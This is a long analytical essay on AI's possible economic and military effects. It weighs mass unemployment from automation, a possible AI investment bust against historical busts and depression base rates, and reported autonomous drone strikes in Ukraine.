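At the 4% unemployment rate of November 2026, the job-loss rate *s* is about 4% of the job-finding rate *f*. At Citrini's 10.2%, it is about 11%, so the ratio of *s* to *f* would have to rise to 2.7 times its November level. That could happen if layoffs rose by that factor, if job searches took 2.7 times as long, or if each got about 1.65 times worse. A long hiring freeze could therefore cause mass unemployment without a wave of layoffs.

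In the past, displaced workers eventually found other work, because new technology also created new tasks and made people rich enough to buy more. Citrini replies that AI would be able to do the new jobs too. That would be true of AGI but not of the systems of 2026, which still fail at a fair number of short tasks inside the companies that build them.

The speed of job losses matters as much as the final number. If unemployment rose from 4% to 10.2% between November 2026 and June 2028, about 550,000 more people would be unemployed each month. That is more than one and a half times the pace of the recession that began in December 2007. Unemployment then rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years, or by about 350,000 people a month. Recessions can destroy jobs faster than automation does, because a firm that runs out of customers can dismiss people within weeks, but it usually has to reorganise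 the work before it can replace them with AI.

### Where the lost wages go

The company in Citrini's example pays its workers $30 million less. Half of that goes to AI suppliers, who spend some of it on chips, electricity and buildings. The other half goes to shareholders, or to customers if competition forces prices down. Total spending falls only if the recipients save more of the money than the workers did and nobody borrows the extra savings to invest.

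A hypothetical economy that produces 100 shows how large the effect could be. Workers receive 56, which is Citrini's figure for labour's share of American output in 2024, and owners of capital receive 44. Workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 40%. Business investment and government purchases add 32 to spending. AI then reduces labour's share to 46%, as in the memo.

| | Wages | Profits | Household spending | Other spending | Output |
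|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 56 | 44 | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| After, with no response | 39.8 | 46.7 | 54.5 | 32 | 86.5 |
| After, owners invest 5 more | 46 | 54 | 63 | 37 | 100 |
| After, government borrows 5.6 and gives it to workers | 46 | 54 | 68 | 32 | 100 |

At first, workers spend 9 less and owners spend 4 more, so sales fall by 5. Lower sales reduce incomes, and households cut spending by 63 cents for each further dollar of income they lose. The total fall is 5 / (1 − 0.63), or 13.5, which is deeper than the 10% fall that counts as a depression. Owners gain less than 3 instead of the 10 they expected, because their customers are poorer.

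Owners can prevent the slump by investing 5 of the 6 they would otherwise save. The government can also prevent it by borrowing 5.6 and giving the money to workers, who spend 90% of it. Borrowing and transferring half as much would leave output at about 93. If the government taxed owners instead of borrowing, it would have to transfer 10, because the owners would then spend less.

The example also shows when Citrini's claim about brakes would hold. Near the new level, each further percentage-point fall in labour's share reduces output by about 1.2. The spiral would keep going only if every fall of 1 in output led firms to automate away at least another 0.86 points of labour's share. Recessions seem to encourage automation. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most of the routine jobs the United States lost after the mid-1980s disappeared in or around recessions. But firms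 with weak sales also have less money to spend on AI, and falling wages reduce the savings from replacing people.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) presents a fuller model of the same spiral, intended as a stress test, not a prediction. In the model, rapid AI adoption can reduce demand enough to cause a crisis. Its depth depends on how quickly people find new kinds of work and how governments respond. Large transfers can fully offset the lost demand if they come fast enough, but they might come late because output, productivity and profits can all look healthy while household incomes weaken.

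### Whether policy would make up the difference

Central banks usually respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates. In early December 2026, economists expected the US Federal Reserve to raise its main rate to about 4.1%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). That would leave it room to cut by about four points. It cut by about five points in 2007 and 2008, and unemployment still reached 10%. Inflation was also above the Fed's 2% target in late 2026, which could make the Fed slower to cut rates, although a collapse in spending would bring inflation down.

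Governments can do more by giving people money. In 2020 American unemployment briefly passed 14%, yet households' total disposable income rose that year because Congress sent out payments and raised unemployment benefits. Citrini notes that the government accepted deficits of 15% of output in the pandemic because everyone expected them to be temporary. Voters might resist paying displaced workers for many years, especially while output and share prices were still rising. A severe slump lasting a year or two is easier to imagine than one lasting a decade, because it requires only that policymakers react slowly.

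The financial steps would make a slump worse but probably could not start one. Citrini puts private lending of this kind at over $2.5 trillion, and in the memo large fund managers report that software makes up 7–13% of their assets. If a tenth of these loans were to software companies, all of those companies defaulted, and lenders got back 58 cents on the dollar, they would lose about $105 billion, which is small compared with yearly American output of roughly $30 trillion. The mortgage market is far larger, at about $13 trillion, but homeowners default in large numbers only after many well-paid people have been out of work for a long time. Even in the memo, the mortgage crisis has not fully arrived by June 2028.

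### Citadel's rebuttal

Two days after the memo appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by Frank Flight, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was fairly stable. He expected adoption to follow the usual S-shaped curve, slow at first and slow again at the end. He also expected heavy demand to raise the price of computing power, which would limit the replacement of workers because firms would keep anyone who was cheaper than the machine.

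His main argument was that higher productivity reduces costs, which raises profits or lowers prices, so somebody has more to spend. For AI to cause a lasting fall in demand, he argued, adoption would have to speed up sharply, machines would have to replace nearly all labour, investment would have to absorb little of the gains, and governments would have to do nothing. Computing power would also have to grow without limit.

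The Fortune headline *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) overstates what this reply achieved. Demand can fall short long before AI replaces nearly all labour. In the example above, moving 10% of national income from workers to owners was enough. Lower prices also do not reduce a laid-off worker's mortgage payment. Adoption data from early 2026 cannot rule out a jump after AI systems become reliable enough to work alone.

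Flight's argument is stronger on investment and government action, since either could close the gap. In *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, Bloch starts from Citrini's premise of very capable AI and reaches the opposite conclusion, which shows how much these forecasts depend on such assumptions.

### A smaller share for workers without a slump

Citrini argues that interest rate cuts could not solve the crisis because AI has made human intelligence less valuable. This argument combines two problems. Lower interest rates and government transfers can restore total spending, but not a displaced worker's old salary. In the last two rows of the table, output is back at 100 but wages are still 46.

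Total wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. If that share went from 56% to 46%, total wages would fall only if output grew by less than 22%. Preventing a fall would take growth of 5% a year over Citrini's four years, which rich countries rarely achieve, or 2% a year over ten years, which is ordinary.

Something similar happened early in the industrial revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of factory workers in Manchester. Demand did not collapse, because factory owners invested their profits in more factories, but workers waited two generations for a substantial share of the gains.

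In a 2024 paper, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled how AGI could affect wages. In their model, AI automates the tasks that need the least computation first, then moves on to more demanding ones. Automation raises the value of the tasks that still need people, but it also crowds more workers into fewer tasks. If some work always remains too complex for AI, and investment keeps pace with automation, wages can go on rising. If AI eventually takes over every task, wages rise at first but collapse before the last task is automated, while output grows faster than ever. The model leaves out shortages of demand, so the collapse in wages does not depend on a recession, and stimulating the economy would not prevent it. Workers would need another source of income, such as transfers or shares in the companies.

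### What has happened to jobs so far

The most prominent evidence that AI is already reducing employment is a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The study uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could help with.

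After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment for this age group in the most exposed occupations is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from dismissals, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to complete tasks for them instead of working alongside it.

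Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They found that young workers' employment fell 18 percentage points more in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for exposure to interest rates, a rival explanation, barely changed this difference. Controlling for remote work reduced it to 15 points, and controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halved it to 9. With all three controls, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. The education result is hard to interpret because AI mainly affects graduate jobs, so controlling for the share of graduates may remove part of AI's own effect.

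The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and some of it began to appear before ChatGPT was released. An October 2026 update to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* reports that the decline among young workers in exposed jobs had deepened, with faint signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Occupations suited to remote work are often also exposed to AI. When considered separately, a large increase (two standard deviations) in either AI exposure or suitability for remote work predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert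 and Schindler estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall relative to senior hiring in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. A working paper by the economist Joshua Mask, described by Temple University (2026), also suggests that remote work may be hurting young job seekers and finds no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

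But remote work does not easily explain why the Stanford gap kept widening until mid-2026. Controlling for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's own measure removed only a small part of the gap. One study tracks the number of young people employed, and the other tracks the mix of new hires. AI and remote work may both be causes. The article in Forked Lightning argues that remote work helped AI by breaking office jobs into separate tasks that a computer can take over.

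Studies of whole workforces have found much less:

- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours through 2024. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.
- Martha Gimbel and colleagues, at Yale University and the Brookings Institution, measured how quickly Americans were moving between occupations. By mid-2025 the mix had changed only slightly faster than it did when the internet spread, and the change had begun before ChatGPT.
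- Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported in 2026 that employment in computer systems design had fallen since late 2022, while pay there had risen about twice as fast as in the whole economy. He suggests that AI replaces the textbook knowledge of beginners and makes experience more valuable.

The Danish data predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what more capable systems will do. In the newer ADP data, employment across all ages still grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 6% overall.

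Even the Stanford gap is small relative to the whole labour market. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations. If AI caused the entire 19% gap and none of the affected workers found other work, it would have eliminated less than 1% of all jobs. Mass unemployment would require the pattern to spread to experienced workers, and there is little sign of that so far.

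### The forecasts against the latest figures

In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The unemployment rate was 4.2% then and 4.0% eighteen months later. The five-year end of his range falls in May 2030.

Citrini dated some of the steps in its scenario, which makes the early part easier to check. The actual jobs figures come from The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*, and the bond yield comes from the Los Angeles Times.

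| Measure | Citrini scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings, October 2026 | Below 5.5 million | 7.7 million |
| Unemployed people per opening, October 2026 | About 1.7 | About 0.9 |
| Yield on ten-year US government bonds, late 2026 | Falling from 4.3% towards 3.2% | 5.04% in early December |
| New weekly claims for unemployment benefit | 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027 | Lowest in more than 57 years in late November 2026 |

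The spiral had not begun on Citrini's schedule. But the job market was weaker than the unemployment rate suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and hourly pay was only 3% higher than a year before, the smallest gain in almost six years. The labour force had also shrunk by about 1.04 million people in a year, according to International Business Times UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. Economists mostly attribute this to retirement and tighter immigration. Even if all of those people had stayed in the labour force and failed to find work, unemployment would have been only about 4.6%.

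For now, AI may be creating more jobs than it destroys. *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that data centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October. Partly because of this boom, factories added 101,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 and construction firms added 95,000. These jobs would go first if investment in AI fell.

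The number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 10 million, or 240,000 a month, for unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030. That is about two-thirds of the pace after the recession began in December 2007, kept up for nearly twice as long. Reaching 20% would require an increase of about 650,000 a month for three and a half years, nearly double the pace of that recession. The lower end of Amodei's range is still possible, most plausibly if a recession begins just as firms learn to do without new staff. The upper end would require AI to replace experienced workers across most of the economy before 2030.

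## An investment bust

An economic crisis could also start if AI earns less than investors expected. Technology companies are building data centres before they know how much customers will pay for AI services. If sales fall short, the companies will cut spending, and the damage to the wider economy will depend largely on who lent them money.

### How a bust would unfold

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, equal to about 2.4% of yearly American output, although they spend part of it abroad. Common Dreams cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the whole industry could spend over $1 trillion worldwide that year. According to an OECD report quoted in TASS's *OECD raises 2026 global GDP growth forecast to 3.2%* (2026), American digital investment is well above its dot-com peak as a share of output.

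Companies increasingly borrow to pay for AI investment. In October, the International Monetary Fund found that the largest cloud companies were relying more on bonds, and that hedge funds and other investors were borrowing to buy AI shares. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports both findings in *صندوق النقد* (2026).

OpenAI has committed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Spread over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. The roughly $130 billion it held at the end of September would cover about eight months of that spending.

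Suppliers and customers also finance each other. In a typical "circular" deal, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but no outside customer has paid anything yet. If the developer doesn't later find enough customers, the chip maker loses both its investment and a buyer. The IMF counted 14 such deals since 2023, with about $300 billion of share purchases, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised spending on chips and services. The promised spending exceeds the funding by $450 billion, which has to come from customers or new investors.

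Disappointing sales would hit share prices first, as they did on a small scale in late 2026. South Korea's main share index fell 5.5% on 13 October during a sell-off of AI shares across Asia, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). In early December, shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor that owns part of OpenAI, fell by as much as 10% after news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* adds that OpenAI was by then seeking $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

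Lower valuations make it harder for companies to raise their next round of funding, and circular deals can stop at the same time. Tim Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, estimated that AI companies would lose at least $50 billion of funding if the chip designer Nvidia stopped making such deals (24 Chasa's *Кристалина Георгиева*).

Borrowing can then force investors to sell. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of AI shares, half of them bought with a loan, and its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least half of the shares' value. If prices fall by 20%, the shares are worth $80 million and the fund's own stake is $30 million. It has to sell $20 million of shares, a quarter of what it has left, and those sales push prices down further.

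Companies that cannot refinance their loans may default. Banks and private lending funds would bear some of the losses and might then lend less to everyone else. The OECD notes in Al Bayan's *منظمة التعاون الاقتصادي* (2026) that the cost of insuring against default by big American AI companies has already risen relative to the cost for other borrowers with good credit ratings. The increase is a sign of greater worry, but these companies are still among the most profitable in the world.

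If the four companies halved their spending, the cut would be roughly $360 billion, or 1.2% of American output. The actual loss of output would be smaller, because many of the chips come from abroad. If American households also lost 20% on $50 trillion of shares and spent 3 cents less for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by $300 billion, or another 1% of output. Together these would offset about a year of normal growth. The industry would still be very large after such a bust, with the companies spending only slightly less than their 2025 total of about $410 billion.

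### What the spending has to earn

Investors need to get their money back, plus a return, before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. If they spend an amount *C*, the equipment lasts *n* years and they want a yearly return of *r*, they need a yearly gross profit of

C · r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)).

Earning a 10% return on $725 billion of spending, if the equipment lasts six years, would require about $166 billion of gross profit a year. Gross profit here means revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff, without subtracting the cost of the equipment.

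| Life of the equipment | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $204 billion | $229 billion | $254 billion |
| 6 years | $143 billion | $166 billion | $192 billion |
| 10 years | $94 billion | $118 billion | $144 billion |

These figures cover a single year's spending. If the four companies kept investing $725 billion every year, they would need about $1 trillion in annual gross profit by the sixth year.

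OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to an August Reuters report that cited one source. Both figures are unaudited projections and come from unnamed people. OpenAI's measure adds income from current subscriptions to recent usage extended over a year. Its revenue in the third quarter was about $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year. Axios had put the annualised figure near $70 billion in September, but Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* cites a source who put it at $50 billion that month. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so audited accounts should soon make its position clearer.

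The two companies' combined revenue is about $115 billion, less than the required $166 billion even before costs. If half of that revenue remained after running costs, it would cover about a third of the requirement.

But this comparison leaves out much of what the data centres earn. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to many other businesses. Google and Meta use AI to choose which adverts people see, and the extra income counts as advertising revenue. Some of the $725 billion pays for warehouses or ordinary cloud services, and buildings last much longer than chips. The comparison also leaves out some costs. The 2025 spending has to pay for itself too, which takes another $94 billion a year on the same assumptions, and other companies are building data centres. The figures therefore show that the investment depends on rapid growth in sales, not that it is already failing.

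The leading AI companies' sales had been growing several-fold a year, and if that continued, it would close the gap quickly. The stall in OpenAI's sales in October and November is a warning, since the November figure was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The Wall Street Journal's sources largely blamed a poorly received model, GPT-6.2, so the problem may not extend to OpenAI's competitors. Two months of sales at one company are too little evidence to settle the question.

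Economists' growth estimates give another way to judge the $1 trillion target. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American productivity by only 0.7% over ten years. If output worldwide rose by the same percentage, the gain would be worth roughly $800 billion a year, so AI companies would miss the target even if they kept all of it. A gain of 2.5%, at the low end of the OECD's estimates in *Miracle or Myth?*, would be worth about $3 trillion, and the companies would have to keep a third of it. Competition makes that difficult, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already cut some prices. If AI spreads as slowly as the cautious economists expect, investors will probably lose money on some of what they are building now.

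### What official bodies have warned of

The OECD's *Economic Outlook* of December 2026 includes a simulation in which energy stays expensive, share prices fall worldwide and investors demand a higher return for taking risks. World growth would then be about 2.6% in 2027 and 2.7% in 2028, compared with the 3.3% the OECD otherwise expects in both years.

Common Dreams presented this as the result of an "AI-Fueled Market Crash", but the simulation also includes the energy shock from the war with Iran. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, called it "a pretty doom and gloom scenario" and said it was not a prediction for the next year. In September the OECD had also calculated a loss of 0.7 points for 2027, but from a different mix of expensive energy, extreme weather, rising government bond yields and disappointing returns on AI (Reuters' *OECD expects AI boom to help offset Middle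 East energy shock* (2026)), so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of an AI crash either.

The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a separate scenario in which disappointment over AI's productivity gains or profits leads to a sharp fall in investment. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) reports that, in this scenario, world output would be 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower. These losses are measured against the IMF's main forecast, which already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate. Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, thought a global recession was unlikely even in that scenario.

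That scenario assumes a 20% fall in American shares, which is mild for a bust. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about half its value between 2000 and 2002. A fall that deep could more than double the damage, because forced selling and defaults get worse as prices drop. Countries that make AI equipment would also suffer. According to the IMF, trade in AI goods grew by 29% between 2023 and 2025, while total world trade grew by 8.3%.

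In November the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said the world economy was "standing on one leg", meaning AI. She estimated circular financing at slightly more than $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt. She called the total "not a huge size" but said it had increased rapidly (Daily Tribune's *IMF* (2026)). Three days later she told Bloomberg Television that she saw no major correction but expected "perhaps a little bit more" of a fall, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026).

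Central banks have given similar warnings. In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, about half of it from outside investors and lenders, mostly as debt. It warned that a fall in AI share prices could cause losses on that debt. India's central bank named a repricing of AI shares as a global risk a year later (*OECD hebt Wachstumsprognose auf 3,2 Prozent* (2026)).

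None of these institutions puts a probability on a crash. They expect that economies would keep growing through one, but this is only mildly reassuring because economists have a poor record of predicting recessions. Economies also have less to cushion a new shock than they did before the energy crisis. According to Xinhua's report, the OECD warns that many households have used up savings and governments have stretched their budgets.

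### The railway and dot-com busts

Investors have lost fortunes on useful technologies before.

| Bust | Losses to investors | Effect on output | The technology afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1845–1850 | Railway shares fell by about two-thirds | A financial panic and a short slump | The network roughly tripled between 1844 and 1850 |
| American railways, from 1873 | About a quarter of railway companies went bankrupt | A long slump of disputed depth | Track length more than doubled by 1890 |
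| Dot-com companies, 2000–2002 | The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78% | American output fell by less than 1% | Internet use kept growing |

How the railways were financed explains much of the difference between these slumps. British railway companies raised most of their capital by selling shares, so shareholders took most of the losses. Bad harvests and a collapse in grain prices also contributed to the panic of 1847. American railways relied more heavily on bonds. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. Other banks failed too, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days.

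Losses in the dot-com crash were mostly on shares, though telecommunications companies had borrowed heavily to lay cables. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and the recession was one of the mildest on record. The housing crash of 2007–2009 did far more damage, reducing American output by about 4%, because banks and households had borrowed heavily against houses. An AI bust in 2026 would probably be more like the dot-com crash, since the largest investors are very profitable and can absorb big losses. That could change if debt keeps growing faster than their profits.

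Railways and the internet survived their investment busts, but many other technologies did not. Railway track and fibre-optic cable stay useful for decades, so later companies could buy them cheaply and build new services on them. An AI chip, by contrast, may be obsolete within about six years. A bust would leave behind useful buildings and power connections, but if it lasted several years, most of the chips would need replacing.

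Even so, a bust in the late 2020s would not rule out transformative AI by 2036, because a technology can recover from a bust before its investors do. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the dot-com peak, but its sales kept rising. The Nasdaq took 15 years to return to its peak, and by then the internet had changed shopping, news and advertising.

### From a recession to a depression

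In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, published in 2008, the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa counted about 150 crises in 36 countries, defining a crisis as a fall of at least 10% in output per person. The average fall was a little over 20% and took three and a half years. They estimated that a country had about a 3.5% chance of entering such a crisis in any given year, which compounds to about 30% over ten years.

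This base rate is too high for the United States today because it includes both world wars and many countries with weak institutions. The last American fall of this size came when the government cut military production after the Second World War, and it ended in 1947. Applying Laplace's rule to the 79 years since then gives an 11% chance of another within ten years, from any cause.

In a 2009 working paper, *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, Barro and Ursúa found 195 crashes and 84 depressions in data for 25 countries. They defined a crash as a loss to stock-market investors of at least 25% after inflation, and a depression as a fall in output or consumption of at least 10%. The two coincided in 58 cases, so about 30% of crashes came with a depression. War was involved in 45% of those 58 cases. In peacetime, the chance of a depression given a crash was 20%, and the chance of output or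 consumption falling by at least 25% was 3%.

Even 20% probably overstates the risk from an AI bust. Some of those crashes happened because a depression had already begun or because investors saw one coming. Peacetime depressions in rich countries have been rare since 1950. Finland had one in the early 1990s and Greece had one after 2008, but neither could freely cut interest rates because both had tied their currencies to others. The United States can, and its share crashes of 1973–1974, 2000–2002 and 2007–2009 all passed without a 10% fall in output. Three cases are too few to show that the danger has gone, and high inflation could delay a response. But to cause an American depression, an AI bust would have to do more than five times the damage in the IMF's scenario. The chance of that is probably below 10%.

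### A bust and a spending spiral have different causes

A bust requires AI to disappoint investors, whereas the spiral in Citrini's memo requires AI to work well enough for companies to replace their office workers, so forecasters should estimate the two separately. If someone gave a 3% chance to a depression caused by a bust and a 2% chance to one caused by the spiral, the chance of either would be close to 5%, because the two would rarely happen together.

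The same news can also push the estimates in opposite directions. OpenAI's stalled revenue makes a bust more likely and the rapid replacement of workers less likely. A sudden jump in sales to companies that are cutting staff would have the opposite effect. A forecaster who tracked only the chance of "an economic crisis caused by AI" might see no change in either case, although the most likely kind of crisis, and the best response to it, would have changed.

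An investment bust and job losses from automation can still overlap, because investors can lose money on a technology that works. If several companies, or developers of free models, offered systems able to replace office workers, competition could push prices close to running costs. Employers would then save on wages while the owners of data centres failed to recover what they had spent. Workers would lose income just as construction stopped and lenders took losses, which would be more dangerous than either problem alone.

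## Drones and autonomous weapons

Armies already fight with AI-guided weapons, while an economic crisis caused by AI is still a forecast. Small drones cause most of the battlefield casualties in Ukraine, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted by The Straits Times. People still steer the great majority of these drones. It is less clear how many decisions armies will hand to software by 2036, and whether that would change who wins wars or how often wars start.

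### Four levels of autonomy

"Autonomous drone" can mean an aircraft that flies itself to a point on a map or one that decides whom to kill. The table separates four levels of autonomy by what a person still decides.

| Level | What a person decides | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Everything, up to the moment of impact | Millions of drones |
| Terminal guidance | Which target to attack | Both sides in Ukraine, on a small share of their drones |
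| Target selection by the weapon | The area, and what kinds of object to look for | A few reported cases, mostly experimental |
| Large coordinated swarms | The mission | No confirmed case, though small groups have fought |

Remote piloting needs no further breakthrough. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone uses video from its camera to fly the drone into the target. But the enemy can jam the radio link, and even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it.

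Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target already chosen. In Salon, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, describes a Ukrainian drone that lost contact with its operator in November 2025 but still hit what was probably a Russian tank, because the operator had already selected it as the target. Russia fits similar software to some of its Geran long-range drones, which are based on an Iranian design.

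McAuliffe writes that no reliable count exists of drones with autonomous functions, but reports suggest they are a small percentage of the millions used so far. Auterion, an American supplier, has delivered tens of thousands of AI kits to Ukraine, which is consistent with a small percentage. Terminal guidance will become standard only if it stays cheap and can track a target through smoke, movement and decoys. Armies will probably achieve both well before 2036.

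An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target after launch without another human decision. Simple versions have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars when they switch on. A radar can be identified by its signal, and few civilians own one. Recognising a truck or a person in a camera image is much harder. Autonomous weapons would become common only if commanders trusted the software's choices and governments allowed their use.

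A commander would only have to give a large swarm its mission, and the drones would divide the work among themselves. To do this, they would have to stay in contact despite jamming. A swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, since an operator can pick every target and leave only the coordination to software.

### Evidence of drones choosing targets

Russia reportedly introduced the V2U, a winged attack drone, in early 2025. Ukrainian specialists found a small commercial computer designed to run AI software in recovered V2Us. Versions recovered late that year no longer had the communications equipment that would suggest an operator was in control. McAuliffe concludes that the V2U is set up to select and attack targets by itself.

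This is good evidence of what the drone can do, but it doesn't show what happened on any particular flight, and it comes from a country at war with the drone's maker. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in April 2026 only that Russia had "probably" used a fully autonomous system in combat, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026).

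The best-documented strike took place on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. A small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its onboard software then chose the exact point to hit, probably the propane tanks.

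Rzeczpospolita's Polish account of the investigation, *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, reports that specialists found no antennas for remote control on the drone. Missing antennas alone are weak evidence of autonomous targeting, because a drone can follow a route programmed before launch. But images and code stored on the drone's computer indicated that developers had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. Bondar said that, if the findings are confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

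Some later coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. The Slovenian site 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* reported that the system had chosen its target entirely by itself. In McAuliffe's account, the system had less autonomy than the V2U because people had picked the petrol station. Whether this was an autonomous attack depends on whether the station or the tank counts as the target. Anyone counting deaths from autonomous weapons in 2036 will face the same problem on a much larger scale.

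The evidence about the attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 is much thinner. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites a Ukrainian investigation for the claim that Russia struck the city with drones using an autonomous guidance system. She adds that some Russian designs can find and select targets without an operator, but does not say that any drone did so that day. "Autonomous guidance" could also mean terminal guidance, or navigation without satellites.

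Kryzhanivska also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who wrote that Russia had sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. He believes Russia is using the city to tune its guidance software. That would explain why Russia attacked in daylight, when these drones are less effective than at night, but it is still a guess about Russia's motives.

Ukraine has made similar claims about its own weapons. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who has served as its defence minister, said Ukraine had struck Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets without a radio link to a pilot. He gave no date for the strikes and said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. About two years earlier, supposedly autonomous Ukrainian drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut. Other reports said the drones were preprogrammed, so it is unclear whether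 software chose the targets.

Governments and manufacturers benefit from appearing ahead in this technology, so their announcements are weak evidence. The cases make it probable that some weapons in Ukraine have chosen their own targets, but they do not suggest that this is routine.

### Small swarms and their sceptics

Drone swarms used in combat have so far been small. The Ukrainian company Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025, with one scout drone and two bombers under a single operator. The operator uses the scout to find a target, which the bombers then attack automatically. Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, says its technology has been in combat since April 2024, and the company has tested swarms of up to 25 drones.

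Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, lets drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until the operator assigns targets. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard says it has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individually flown drones. In both systems, a person still picks the target, and Fink wants that to continue because he does not trust the technology to judge which targets matter.

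Russia's V2U drones can also attack in groups, in a fixed order of priority. If one loses sight of the drone ahead, it may attack out of turn and misdirect the others.

On 13 March 2026 Russian military commentators described much larger attacks, in which 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones struck a narrow part of the front. They said the strikes allowed Ukrainian troops to advance rapidly. The Economist's article says only that swarms may have played a role, and hundreds of separately piloted drones could look much like a swarm to the soldiers under attack.

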